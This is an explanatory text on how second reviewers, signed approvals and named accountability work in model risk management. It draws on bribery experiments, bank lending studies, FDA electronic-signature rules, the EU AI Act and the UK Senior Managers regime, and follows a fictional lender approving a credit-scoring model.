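The last column shows that officials who started out against a corrupt deal gave in more often than not, even though they could have blocked it by sticking to their choice. Schikora sorted the officials' messages into 132 statements. Of these, 56% included an argument about strategy, mostly that the pair should cooperate so that the briber would keep paying. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. Pairs were also more likely than individuals to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

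Two-person checking is weaker when both people profit from the same decision, because each has a reason to persuade the other. When two officials split a bribe, corruption was slightly less common than when each received the full amount (42% compared with 47%), though a difference of that size could be chance. Bribers partly made up for the split by offering more.

Shared blame could weaken the control too. If two people approve something, each may feel only half responsible, or assume that the other has thought it through. The Sydney researchers suggest this as one reason why nurses' double-checks caught so little. Schikora's experiment is weaker evidence about shared blame than about shared gain, because it did not measure blame separately. Schikora suggests that each official may have felt the full moral burden, which would explain why bribers had to offer pairs more.

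The setting was also artificial. One unit was worth five cents, nobody could be caught, and an honest official had no way to report a dishonest partner. A bank employee who colludes with a colleague risks their career and perhaps prison. The sample was also small, with only 28 pairs of officials.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the side paying the bribe rather than the side receiving it, so two people had to decide whether to pay. As an example of a company using the rule this way, they note that Siemens stressed it in its internal guidelines after its bribery scandal. Their game included a 0.3% chance of detection, which led to exclusion from the experiment. Adding a second person made no difference when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

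It isn't clear why two bribers behave better over repeated rounds and two officials behave worse. A cautious partner may find it easier to argue against spending money in the hope of a favour than against accepting money already offered. The two experiments also differed in the risk of detection. Whatever the reason, a veto seems to offer weak protection when the people who hold it gain from not using it.

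### A second opinion on loans

Bank lending is a closer parallel to model review, because the second person there assesses someone else's judgement. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of 3,661 small businesses at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. A formula scored each client's accounts and repayment record. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as the quality of the firm's management, and could override the resulting rating by filing a written reason. Ratings ran from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely).

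For 77% of these ratings, a credit officer had to approve the loan officer's proposal and could change it. Loan officers knew in advance when a proposal would need approval, because this depended on their rank and on how much the bank stood to lose on the client. The loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

When loan officers expected a second person to review a rating, they proposed one about 0.2 notches higher, equivalent to an extra notch for one client in five. Credit officers partly anticipated this and lowered the proposals by 0.12 notches on average. In the raw averages, the two together still raised ratings about 0.1 notches more than loan officers did on their own.

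The credit officers mostly corrected the inflation they could see. They reversed about one override in six, but had little effect on inflation that came through the seven questions, where a loan officer might describe an average management team as above average. Experienced loan officers had apparently learned this, as they inflated ratings mainly through the questions, while newer colleagues relied on overrides. Having a rating corrected didn't make a loan officer inflate less the next time.

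Brown and colleagues could also match ratings to later defaults at two of the banks, with 161 defaults among 3,889 ratings. Clients whose ratings loan officers had raised were less likely to default, so the loan officers had information that the formula didn't capture. This was true whether or not a second person was involved. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to defaults.

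The banks didn't assign approval at random, and other differences between them could explain part of the inflation. To reduce this problem, the researchers left out six banks where an override itself triggered a review, and repeated the analysis at the one bank with a good mix of both kinds of rating. The effect there was uncertain and about half as large, unless they stopped adjusting for the loan officers' experience. The result on defaults is weaker still, because a corrected rating can lead to tighter loan terms, which may prevent the default that the credit officer feared. The correction would then look pointless in the data even though it had worked.

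Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank from 2008 to 2011 and reached a much more favourable result. The bank's computer sorted applications by credit rating and loan size relative to property value. Loan officers could approve the safer ones alone. For riskier ones, a risk manager in a central office read the file, discussed it with the loan officer by email or telephone, and accepted or rejected the application, usually within a day or two.

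In May 2009 the bank began sending more applications to the risk managers. For the newly covered loans, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% relative to loans the change didn't affect. Berg also compared loans just on either side of the new cut-off. On the safer side, where risk managers didn't review applications, 4.4% of loans defaulted. Approval by a risk manager lowered the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points.

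Loan officers could try to avoid this scrutiny by adjusting an applicant's figures until they were allowed to decide alone. The bank's system had kept the first figures they entered, so Berg could account for these adjustments, and the effect remained.

The risk managers rejected about a fifth of the applications they saw. Rejecting applications at random wouldn't lower the default rate among the rest, so the managers must have picked out worse ones. One was for an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, for which the applicants had set aside no money. Berg estimates that the rejected loans would have defaulted at about twice the group's average rate. With an average of 5%, that is 10% over two years, although the paper prints 15%. At either rate, Berg thinks the bank would probably have lost money on them.

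Greater experience doesn't seem to explain the risk managers' success, because they made as much difference to the loans of experienced loan officers as to those of beginners. Berg credits the risk managers' incentives. The bank paid loan officers for volume, whereas risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults.

Opposed incentives can't fully explain the difference, since the Swiss credit officers had them too. The kind of evidence probably matters too. A stranger in another city can check the income statement and property appraisal in a mortgage file. An opinion that a small firm has good managers is much harder to check, and the person best placed to give it wants to make the loan. The European risk managers could also reject an application outright, whereas the Swiss study covered only changes to a rating.

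### When a second person helped, and what carries over to models

Second checks did seem to help the Sydney nurses when they chose to make them. The hospital left the decision to the nurse for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for a second check on 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with these checks and 37 without, and most of the difference came from dose-size errors. All but seven of the 416 checks were prompted, so prompting alone can't explain why the compulsory checks achieved so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two things at once, and undistracted nurses may make fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for both experience and multitasking, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

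A lender could apply this by asking Novak to list the parts of version 3.2 he is least sure about. The list would give Rao questions to investigate without giving her the answers. It shouldn't replace the rest of her review, because Novak can't list mistakes he doesn't suspect.

Some of the reasons compulsory hospital checks fail apply less to model reviews. A nurse may make the same check many times a day until it becomes automatic, and has to leave other patients to do it. Rao has weeks for a review and may do only a few a year. She is much less likely to rush her approval than a nurse whose colleague is waiting to give an injection.

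Prompting, however, is probably a bigger problem for Rao than for a nurse, because the nurse hears one number and Rao receives a whole file of arguments that the model works. Drawing her own sample would make her review more like an independent check, but no hospital trial has settled whether independent checks catch more errors. The Sydney policy also shows how easily people drop these checks in practice, so a lender that wants Rao to draw a sample should ask to see it.

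The findings from the Swiss banks suggest that Novak may also behave differently because he knows Rao will review his work. If she always reruns his accuracy figures, he has good reason to get them right. He might be more optimistic about things she can't easily test, such as how applicants the lender refused would have repaid. An experienced developer will know which parts of a file reviewers tend to accept. Rao would do better to spend less time on the figures she can reproduce in an afternoon and more on the judgements behind them.

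Rao is in the strongest position if, like the mortgage risk managers, she can check the facts, can refuse, and gains nothing from approving. If she and Novak both received a bonus when version 3.2 launched, they would be closer to the two officials in Munich. Those officials persuaded each other in a minute, and a model review allows weeks of conversation. Rao has more to lose than a few euros if a bad model comes to light, which should make her harder to persuade, but the bribery games didn't measure how much harder.

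Berg's comparison would be hard to repeat for models. A bank makes thousands of loans and learns within two years which ones went bad, but it approves far fewer models, and a poor one may go unnoticed for a long time. The simulator method is more practical. A lender could give its reviewers a model file with known mistakes, such as a batch of monthly incomes among the annual ones, and count how many they find. The reviewers would have to believe the file was real, since people who expect a planted error look harder than usual.

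## What a signature on a model approval records

Once Anita Rao has reported on version 3.2, the lender needs a record of what each person agreed to. A line reading "Approved, M. Hale" doesn't identify the file Martin Hale approved. It also doesn't show whether he vouches for the tests or only for the decision to use the model.

A full sign-off records who signed, exactly what they signed, what the signature means and when they signed. The firm's system must also stop anyone from moving the signature to a different document. The fictional lender collected four signatures for version 3.2.

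| Signer | Item signed | Stated meaning | Date and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel Novak, developer | Model file and documentation | Authorship: he built this version and the documentation describes it accurately | 19 January 2026, 16:10 |
| Anita Rao, reviewer | Validation report | Review: she ran the tests in the report and stands by its findings | 5 March 2026, 17:25 |
| Martin Hale, approver | Approval statement | Approval: the lender may use this version on the stated conditions | 12 March 2026, 11:40 |
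| Joan Keller, owner | Approval statement | Responsibility: her department will keep to the conditions | 13 March 2026, 09:15 |

If someone later finds monthly figures in the annual income column, the record shows who prepared the data and who tested them. Hale can fairly reply that he relied on Rao's report, but he can't claim that someone else approved the model for use. If the software never sends applicants with short credit histories to a loan officer, Keller has to explain why, because she signed for the condition requiring it.

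The time of a signature can matter as much as the date. Suppose Rao had corrected an error in her report at 15:00 on 12 March. Hale signed at 11:40 that day, so he would have relied on the uncorrected version. If the lender had recorded only dates, nobody could tell which version he had seen.

### Evidence, caution and a clear line

Lawyers were asking what formalities achieve long before firms had models to approve. The best-known American answer comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose article "Consideration and Form" (1941) is about why courts enforce some promises and not others. English and American courts generally enforced a promise only if the person receiving it gave something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Something worth as little as a peppercorn could be enough, so the requirement was partly a formality, like a wax seal.

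*From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000) summarises the purposes Fuller gave for legal formalities. They provide good evidence of what people agreed, make people think before committing themselves, and draw a clear line between promises the courts will enforce and promises they won't. Fuller called this last purpose the channeling function. All three purposes apply to a sign-off, although its force comes from the firm's policies and its regulator's rules rather than contract law.

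The lender will need the evidence when the applicant it refused in September complains. By then Hale may not remember what he approved in March, and if the model has turned out badly, he has a reason to remember it selectively.

Signers have to be cautious before they sign. European legal systems often require a guarantee of someone else's debt to be in writing. According to Max-EuP's *Formal Requirements*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, people holding a pen concentrate on whether they really want to be bound. Clicking a button makes Hale pause much less. The lender could restore some of that pause by making him type the conditions of use instead of ticking a box beside them.

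A clear rule about what counts as approval helps when a reviewer only half-approves a model. Suppose Hale emails Keller on 10 March that version 3.2 "looks fine". If only a sign-off in the model record counts, that email doesn't allow Keller to launch. Kennedy notes that someone who failed to use a required legal form got no enforceable promise, however plain their intention was, and the lender's software can be equally strict. The rule also protects Hale, who can give an early opinion without fear that it will be treated as a decision. Morris Cohen, in a 1933 passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, compared signing papers with shaking hands on a bargain and taking an oath of office. He thought people need such ceremonies to mark distinctions they would otherwise see less clearly.

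Fuller also thought that the situation sometimes serves the same purpose as a formality. Kennedy's example is written business guarantees, where he reads Fuller as seeing no good reason to require more than the writing. By the same reasoning, a dated message in a project tracker may be enough to approve a forecast of call-centre traffic.

### What US drug makers' electronic signatures must show

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the most detailed rules on electronic signatures, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 11 applies to electronic records that the FDA's other regulations require, such as the signed master production record for a drug. It doesn't bind lenders, but they could adopt most of its requirements.

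FDA rules require a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (FDA, 2024). These details must appear whenever someone views the record on a screen or prints it. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* had the same wording in June 2026.

Companies objected to several of these details when the FDA first proposed them. One assumed it could display a user code, such as "mhale02", in place of a name. The FDA (1997) refused, partly because anybody can read a name and partly because seeing it would impress on signers the importance of what they were doing, which is Fuller's cautionary function. Another company pointed out that the requirement would not prevent inaccurate entries. The FDA agreed, and said its purpose was to document who signed, when, and what they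 meant by it.

The rule also requires a link between the signature and the record, so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature "by ordinary means" to falsify a record. Companies had argued that office procedures would be enough, but the FDA wanted a technical link because procedures are easier to get around and a record may go to another company with different procedures. It added "by ordinary means" after companies complained that a determined forger can defeat any system.

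Companies must make it hard for a signer to disown a signature. The FDA wanted to prevent signers from claiming that they never signed, that they signed a different record, or that somebody altered the record afterwards. Each signature must belong to one individual, and the company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. If the signature uses a code and password, the company must ensure that nobody can use another person's signature without at least one accomplice.

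Companies must also have, and follow, written policies that hold individuals "accountable and responsible" for what they do under their electronic signatures. The FDA replaced "liable", the word in its draft, with "responsible" because the new word suited a wider range of disciplinary measures. Some companies wanted to hold people to their signatures only in cases of deliberate falsification. The FDA accepted that an employee whose signature was stolen through no fault of their own should face limited discipline, but it wouldn't write an exception into the rule because it feared that people would invent "mistakes" to fit it.

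A company has to certify to the FDA, in a letter signed by hand, that it intends its electronic signatures to bind people as handwritten ones do. One letter covers all its employees.

The FDA may revise Part 11. The US government's July 2026 regulatory agenda includes updates to it, according to The FDA Group (2026), a consulting firm. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that such plans often run late, sometimes by several years. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce certain provisions strictly, but Part 11 remains in effect, according to the agency's guidance on that policy.

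### What the word "approved" leaves out

Part 11 would accept "approval" as the complete meaning of Hale's signature. The FDA didn't want lengthy explanations attached to each one. For a batch of tablets this may be enough, because the specification already defines what an acceptable batch is. A scoring model has no such specification, so Hale's statement has to supply the detail:

> Version 3.2 may decide applications for unsecured personal loans until 12 March 2027. I relied on Anita Rao's report of 5 March 2026. She compared recorded incomes with payslips for 300 applications and tested predictions against repayments on loans made in 2024. Nobody has tested how applicants we refused would have repaid, or checked the credit bureau's own records. Loan officers must decide applications from people with under a year of credit history.

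This statement can establish facts that a bare "approved" could not. If the applicant refused in September had ten months of credit history, the statement shows that the model should never have decided the case. If the refusal resulted from a mistake in the credit bureau's records, it shows that Hale approved the model knowing that nobody had checked those records.

Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, proposes a similar record for research and teaching materials made with AI's help. The record identifies the version under review, the checks behind each important claim, the limits of use, the warning signs that should prompt the material's withdrawal, and the resources needed to keep using it. Reviewers score the material on seven dimensions, entering U for unknown, rather than a zero or a pass, where they have no evidence. If any of the four critical scores is unknown and none is known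 to be too low, the material counts as "not established" and can't yet be used. Shintani hasn't tested whether the thresholds are right.

A rule like this would also stop a nervous approver from filling a detailed statement with so many unchecked items that the signature commits them to almost nothing. Hale shouldn't be able to write "data quality not checked" and approve the model anyway, since a reviewer can check data quality and the whole model depends on it. But no reviewer can fully determine how refused applicants would have repaid, so he has to decide whether the lender can accept that gap.

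### How a digital signature works

An electronic signature can be as simple as a password and a click. A digital signature is a kind of electronic signature that uses cryptography to tie the signer to the exact contents of a file. Software calculates a fixed-length number, called a hash, from the whole file, and the signer uses a secret private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature.

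A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, can be worked through by hand. Suppose a model multiplies an applicant's income, debts and missed payments by three weights, 6, 4 and 12.

1. To calculate the hash, the software multiplies the weights by 1, 2 and 3 and adds the results: 6 + 8 + 36 = 50. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 17.
2. To sign, Hale's software raises 17 to the power of his private key, which is 7. This gives 410,338,673. Dividing by 33 leaves 8, and 8 is the signature.
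3. To verify, anyone can raise 8 to the power of Hale's public key, which is 3. This gives 512, and dividing by 33 leaves 17. The result matches the hash of the file, so the check passes.
4. Someone now changes the last weight from 12 to 11. The sum falls to 47 and the hash becomes 14. Hale's signature still gives 17, so the check fails.

The check fails in the same way if someone copies the signature onto another model with a different hash. For this reason, the FDA accepted digital signatures as one way to meet its linking requirement.

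This toy scheme is easy to break. The weights 7, 5 and 11 also produce 50, so a forger could substitute them and still pass the check. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can also work out the private key. Real systems use a hash such as SHA-256, which has values up to 78 digits long and is designed to make it impractical to find a second file with the same hash. In place of 33, a typical RSA key uses a number more than 600 digits long.

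A failed check shows that something has changed, but not what or why. The check can also pass after a change if the changed file wasn't included in the hash. If the lender keeps its 7% cut-off in a separate settings file, for example, a manager could lower it to 5% and refuse many more people while the signature on the model stayed valid. The lender should sign a list that contains the hash of every file affecting the decision, including the settings, the code that prepares the data and the rule that sends some applicants to a loan officer. The list should also include Rao's report and Hale's statement.

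If the scoring system verifies the signature each time it loads the model, it will reject version 3.3 in June until Hale signs for it. Without this check, version 3.3 can run unsigned.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that somebody used this private key to sign this file. To connect the key to Martin Hale, the lender needs a separate record that it checked his identity and gave him the key. The signature doesn't prove that he read the report, understood it or agreed freely. It would still verify if the chief executive had threatened to dismiss him unless he signed. It also doesn't prove when he signed, because the computer's clock could be wrong or could have been reset. An outside time-stamping service can provide evidence of the time, and the FDA compared such services to a public notary in 1997.

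Sharing a password or key destroys most of a signature's value as evidence. The FDA allows a group to share a password for reading records, but not for signing them. If Hale gives his password to an assistant, he can later deny having signed any approval that turns out badly, and the lender will struggle to prove that he did. If a firm keeps the private key on a server that signs every model that passes automatic tests, the signature shows only that the software ran, unless the software had to wait for Hale's approval.

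Stronger protection costs more and slows people down, so the level of protection should depend on the stakes. Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, distinguished signatures good enough for a six-dollar trade among friends from those good enough for a six-figure trade between strangers. For a high-risk model, the lender could keep Hale's key on a small device that he carries and unlocks with a PIN. For the call-centre forecast, a password is probably enough.

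The FDA permits people to delegate their signing authority if the delegate signs their own name and notes whose authority they are using, as in "X for Y" on paper. If Hale's deputy, Ruth Lang, approves a model in his absence, the record should read "Ruth Lang for Martin Hale". If she logged in as Hale, the record would be false, even if he had given permission. The notation doesn't settle which of them answers for the decision, so the lender should decide that in advance and write down which models Lang may approve and until when. Hale shouldn't delegate to Keller, because she owns the model and her approval wouldn't be independent.

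### The gap between the screen and the file

Hale can't read a model file, which may contain thousands of numbers, so he reads a summary on his screen. When he clicks to approve, the software signs a hash of the attached file, not of the summary. If the software has attached an early draft of version 3.2 by mistake, he will have signed the draft, and his signature on it will pass every later check.

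Thieves exploited this gap in February 2025 to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Moving the money required several people to sign. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers viewed transactions, so it showed a routine transfer while their devices signed an instruction that handed over control of the funds. The signatures were genuine, but requiring several of them didn't help because all the signers relied on the same false display.

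The lender can narrow the gap by having Rao include in her report the hash of the file she tested. Before Hale signs, a separate program calculates the hash of the attached file and compares the two. This ensures that he approves the file she tested, but it can't detect a fault that was already in the file when she received it.

### Tools for signing model files

Software developers have signed programs for decades, but tools designed for signing models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had worked on it. The group was mainly concerned about people who download a model from the internet and can't tell whether someone has tampered with it. That spring, NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes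 in its own catalogue.

The tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. A firm can sign with its own private key or with a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation.

The tool also works with Sigstore, a free service that lets people sign without having to look after a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that expires after about ten minutes. It then records the signature in a public log, so people can confirm years later that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. A bank that doesn't want its model releases to appear in a public log can run a private copy of the service or use its own keys.

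OpenSSF designed the tool to show where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. Its signature doesn't show whether the signer created, reviewed or approved the model. If Novak signs the folder as the model's author and the lender treats his signature as an approval, the model can pass without review by a second person. The lender could avoid this by putting Hale's approval statement in the folder with the model before Hale signs it, so that one signature covers both.

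### The EU's signed declaration of conformity

Article 47 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up and sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. A lender that builds a credit-scoring model and uses it under its own name is the provider. The lender assesses this kind of system itself, without an outside body, so it in effect certifies its own model. It must keep the declaration up to date and available to the authorities for ten years. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

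Annex V of the Act sets out the contents:

- the system's name and type, and any other reference needed to identify and trace it
- the provider's name and address
- a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility
- a statement that the system complies with the Act and with any other EU law that requires such a declaration
- a statement that it complies with EU data protection law, if it processes personal data
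- any technical standards the provider relied on
- details of the outside body and its certificate, if there was one
- the place and date, the signature, the signer's name and function, and on whose behalf they signed

The declaration contains much more than "approved", but most of it concerns the provider, which takes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing it up. It includes the signer's name and function, but the signer doesn't have to state what they personally checked. A compliance manager who never met Rao could sign for version 4.0 on the lender's behalf.

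In Fuller's terms, the declaration marks a very clear legal boundary, because the lender can't lawfully put the system into service without it. It is weaker evidence of who did the work, which an investigator would look for in the signed test reports that the Act requires in the technical documentation. The declaration may still make the signer cautious, since a manager asked to sign a claim of full legal compliance has good reason to ask to see those reports.

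### What a committee's approval leaves unclear

Canada's supervisor allows a committee to act as approver, and many firms prefer this for important models. Suppose the lender had sent version 3.2 to a committee of five, and the chair had signed "approved by the Model Risk Committee, 12 March 2026". The entry would be the same whether all five members had agreed, two had voted against, or only three had attended. It also wouldn't show whether anyone had read Rao's report or whether Keller had voted on her own model.

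In 1997 the FDA held that electronic signatures belong to individual people. One company had asked to assign signatures to organisations, and the FDA replied that it didn't regard even a corporate seal as an individual's signature, though a person can sign on an organisation's behalf. The committee's chair signs in this way, and the signature is good evidence that the committee reached a decision but poor evidence of what the other four members thought.

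Minutes can supply what a signature leaves out if they record who attended, how each person voted, who stood aside because of a conflict of interest, and which version of the papers members had. Members may speak less freely if the minutes attribute every remark to them, so it seems better to record votes and reasons for dissent than the whole discussion.

The lender could also require digital signatures from at least three of the five members before its software accepts the model. If each member signs separately, anyone can see who agreed. Some newer methods, called threshold signatures, combine the members' keys to produce a single signature. That signature proves that enough members took part, but many of these methods don't reveal which ones, so a lender that wants to know who approved its model should collect separate signatures.

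## Whether naming a responsible person changes conduct

If version 3.2 goes wrong, Martin Hale could lose his bonus or his job. Some countries add legal penalties. British regulators can fine a senior manager personally and publish the reasons under the manager's name. Parliament also created a criminal offence for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, as Actuarial Post's *PRA documents on whistleblowing and SII for insurers* reported. An American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

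Lawmakers hope that people with this much to lose will take more care before they sign. The evidence is mixed, and the effect depends a good deal on what the person has to answer for and to whom.

### The UK's Senior Managers regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to its most senior posts, called "senior management functions". It also files a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that area instead of working it out from minutes and emails.

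Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. They aren't automatically liable for a breach, because the regulator has to prove that they didn't take those steps. In judging this, the Prudential Regulation Authority considers how long the person had been in the post and how much time they had to act, as it confirmed in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

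At banks within the scope of SS1/23, one of these managers must be accountable for model risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (the full text of SS1/23) specifies that this should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the firm's models. Their duties may include ensuring effective challenge and independent validation, providing enough staff and adequate systems, and acting promptly when model risk exceeds what the board has agreed to accept. Model owners, developers and users remain accountable for their own work on each model.

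Firms told the PRA that the chief risk officer would usually be the right person, although some found the list of duties too prescriptive. In its policy statement PS6/23, the PRA replied that the manager could delegate some duties and a firm could appoint more than one manager, but those appointed would remain accountable for the whole framework. If the invented lender were a British bank covered by SS1/23, Hale would probably hold this role. He would then be accountable for more than his approval of version 3.2. For example, if Anita Rao had too little time to test the model properly, the PRA could ask him why he hadn't given her more staff.

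The PRA expects that making individuals more accountable will get senior managers and boards more involved, and that this will improve how firms manage model risk. The prediction is reasonable, but the PRA offers no measurements to support it.

### How the regime is changing in 2026

British regulators are now trimming the regime, and the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. A firm can let someone cover a temporary or unforeseen vacancy in a senior post without approval. It now has twelve weeks to apply for approval, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time. The stand-in must also follow the conduct rules for senior managers. If Hale fell ill and his deputy, Ruth Lang, ran the risk department for two months, she too would have to take reasonable steps, though the PRA would take her short time in the job into account.

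Firms may also wait up to six months before sending the regulators updated statements of responsibilities, and then need to send only the latest version. A lender that moved responsibility for model risk from Hale to a colleague in May and back in August might never tell the regulators about the colleague. It should keep its own dated copies, because otherwise it may be impossible to work out later who was responsible in June, when version 3.3 went live.

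Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. The government plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation and let the regulators set their own. It also plans to remove the certification part of the regime, under which firms must confirm every year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. Rao could well be one of these staff, since they include people whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers.

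On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed how they would use the new freedom. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that firms would notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. The people appointed would still have to take reasonable steps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. It also acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* were similarly worried about letting firms vet their own appointments.

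The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA proposes to introduce the changes in the second half of that year. The bill they depend on was still at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The reforms would reduce the checks on people before they take a job but keep them personally liable once they are in it.

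### What TSB's chief information officer failed to do

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its computer systems to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform didn't work properly. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems reached all 550 branches. They affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve them fully.

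TSB had hired SABIS, a technology company owned by its Spanish parent bank, to build and run the platform. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had been chief executive of its Spanish arm before he joined TSB. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how he came to vouch for SABIS in the last weeks before the move.

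| Date in April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident of being ready; three of the four suppliers have replied and some tests are unfinished |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier replies; the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
| 17 April | SABIS completes the remaining tests; Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is prepared |
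| 18 April | The board considers the recommendation to go ahead |
| 20 to 22 April | TSB moves to the new platform |

All but one of the suppliers' replies came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca knew work was outstanding when SABIS wrote to him, but he didn't ask for an updated letter before he signed twelve days later. He also didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' replies critically. His statement to the board covered the matter in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board never saw the letter.

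The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter that was partly a statement of good intentions. Months earlier, TSB had moved a few services, such as its mobile app and cash machines, ahead of the rest, and all of them had run into trouble. Abarca had helped write a report on those problems in October 2017, but the PRA faulted him for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest. Having supplier contracts that met the PRA's rules was no defence, because somebody still had to check that the suppliers were doing what the contracts required.

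The PRA made no finding that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of a year's income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The final fine equalled about five and a half weeks' income and came almost five years after the failure. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

A lender that buys its scoring model could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a vendor writes to Hale on 1 March that it expects to finish validating the model before the launch on 16 March. Before signing, Hale would need to find out which tests were unfinished, see their results, and get a new letter. Under SS1/23, the lender's managers remain responsible for a model it buys, and the PRA expects the lender to satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the lender's own standards.

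The TSB case is discouraging but limited evidence about whether naming works. TSB had a named senior manager, a written list of his duties and a signed statement, and the platform still failed. But nobody can count the failures that other named managers prevented by asking one more question. Enforcement is also rare. According to A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, a later fine on a bank's former chief executive was only the second case under these conduct rules to depend on whether a manager took reasonable steps. Managers who looked only at the number of fines might conclude they had little to fear, though losing a career in banking would cost far more than Abarca's fine.

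### Chief executives who certify the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated how well these work.

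The criminal penalties depend on what the signer knew. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive did so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. An honest but careless executive commits no crime under this provision, whereas Abarca was fined in Britain even though he had been honest.

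Even when an executive has signed a false report, it is difficult to prove that he knew it was false. The first chief executive prosecuted under the Act's certification provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. A civil court, which required less proof, later held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

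Certification's effect on executives' behaviour is hard to measure because the same Act also tightened the audit of internal controls and created a new regulator for auditors. If accounts became more honest after 2002, any of these changes could be the cause. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied an earlier order that required the heads of large companies to swear to their accounts in the summer of 2002. Share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company's executives certified on time. This is only weak evidence that the signatures were meaningless, because investors may already have known which companies to distrust.

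### Auditors who sign in their own name

Auditors provide a better test, because several countries changed only whether the public could see the responsible partner's name. One partner at an audit firm leads the check of a company's accounts. Traditionally the audit report carried only the firm's name, so investors couldn't tell who had led the work.

In the United Kingdom, the lead partner has had to sign the audit report personally for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits just before and after the change. They couldn't measure audit quality directly, so they used indirect signs such as small "abnormal accruals", the part of the gap between a company's profits and its cash flow that its ordinary business doesn't explain. A large unexplained gap can mean that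 managers have inflated the profits and the auditor has let them.

After partners began to sign, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies only just met an earnings target. Auditors also qualified their reports more often, which means they reported a problem with the accounts, and audit fees rose. All of this could be explained by partners doing more work because their names were on the report. But the change came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful and companies' profits were unusual. Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies in other countries where the signing rules hadn't changed, but this removes the effect of the crisis only if it hit both groups in much the same way.

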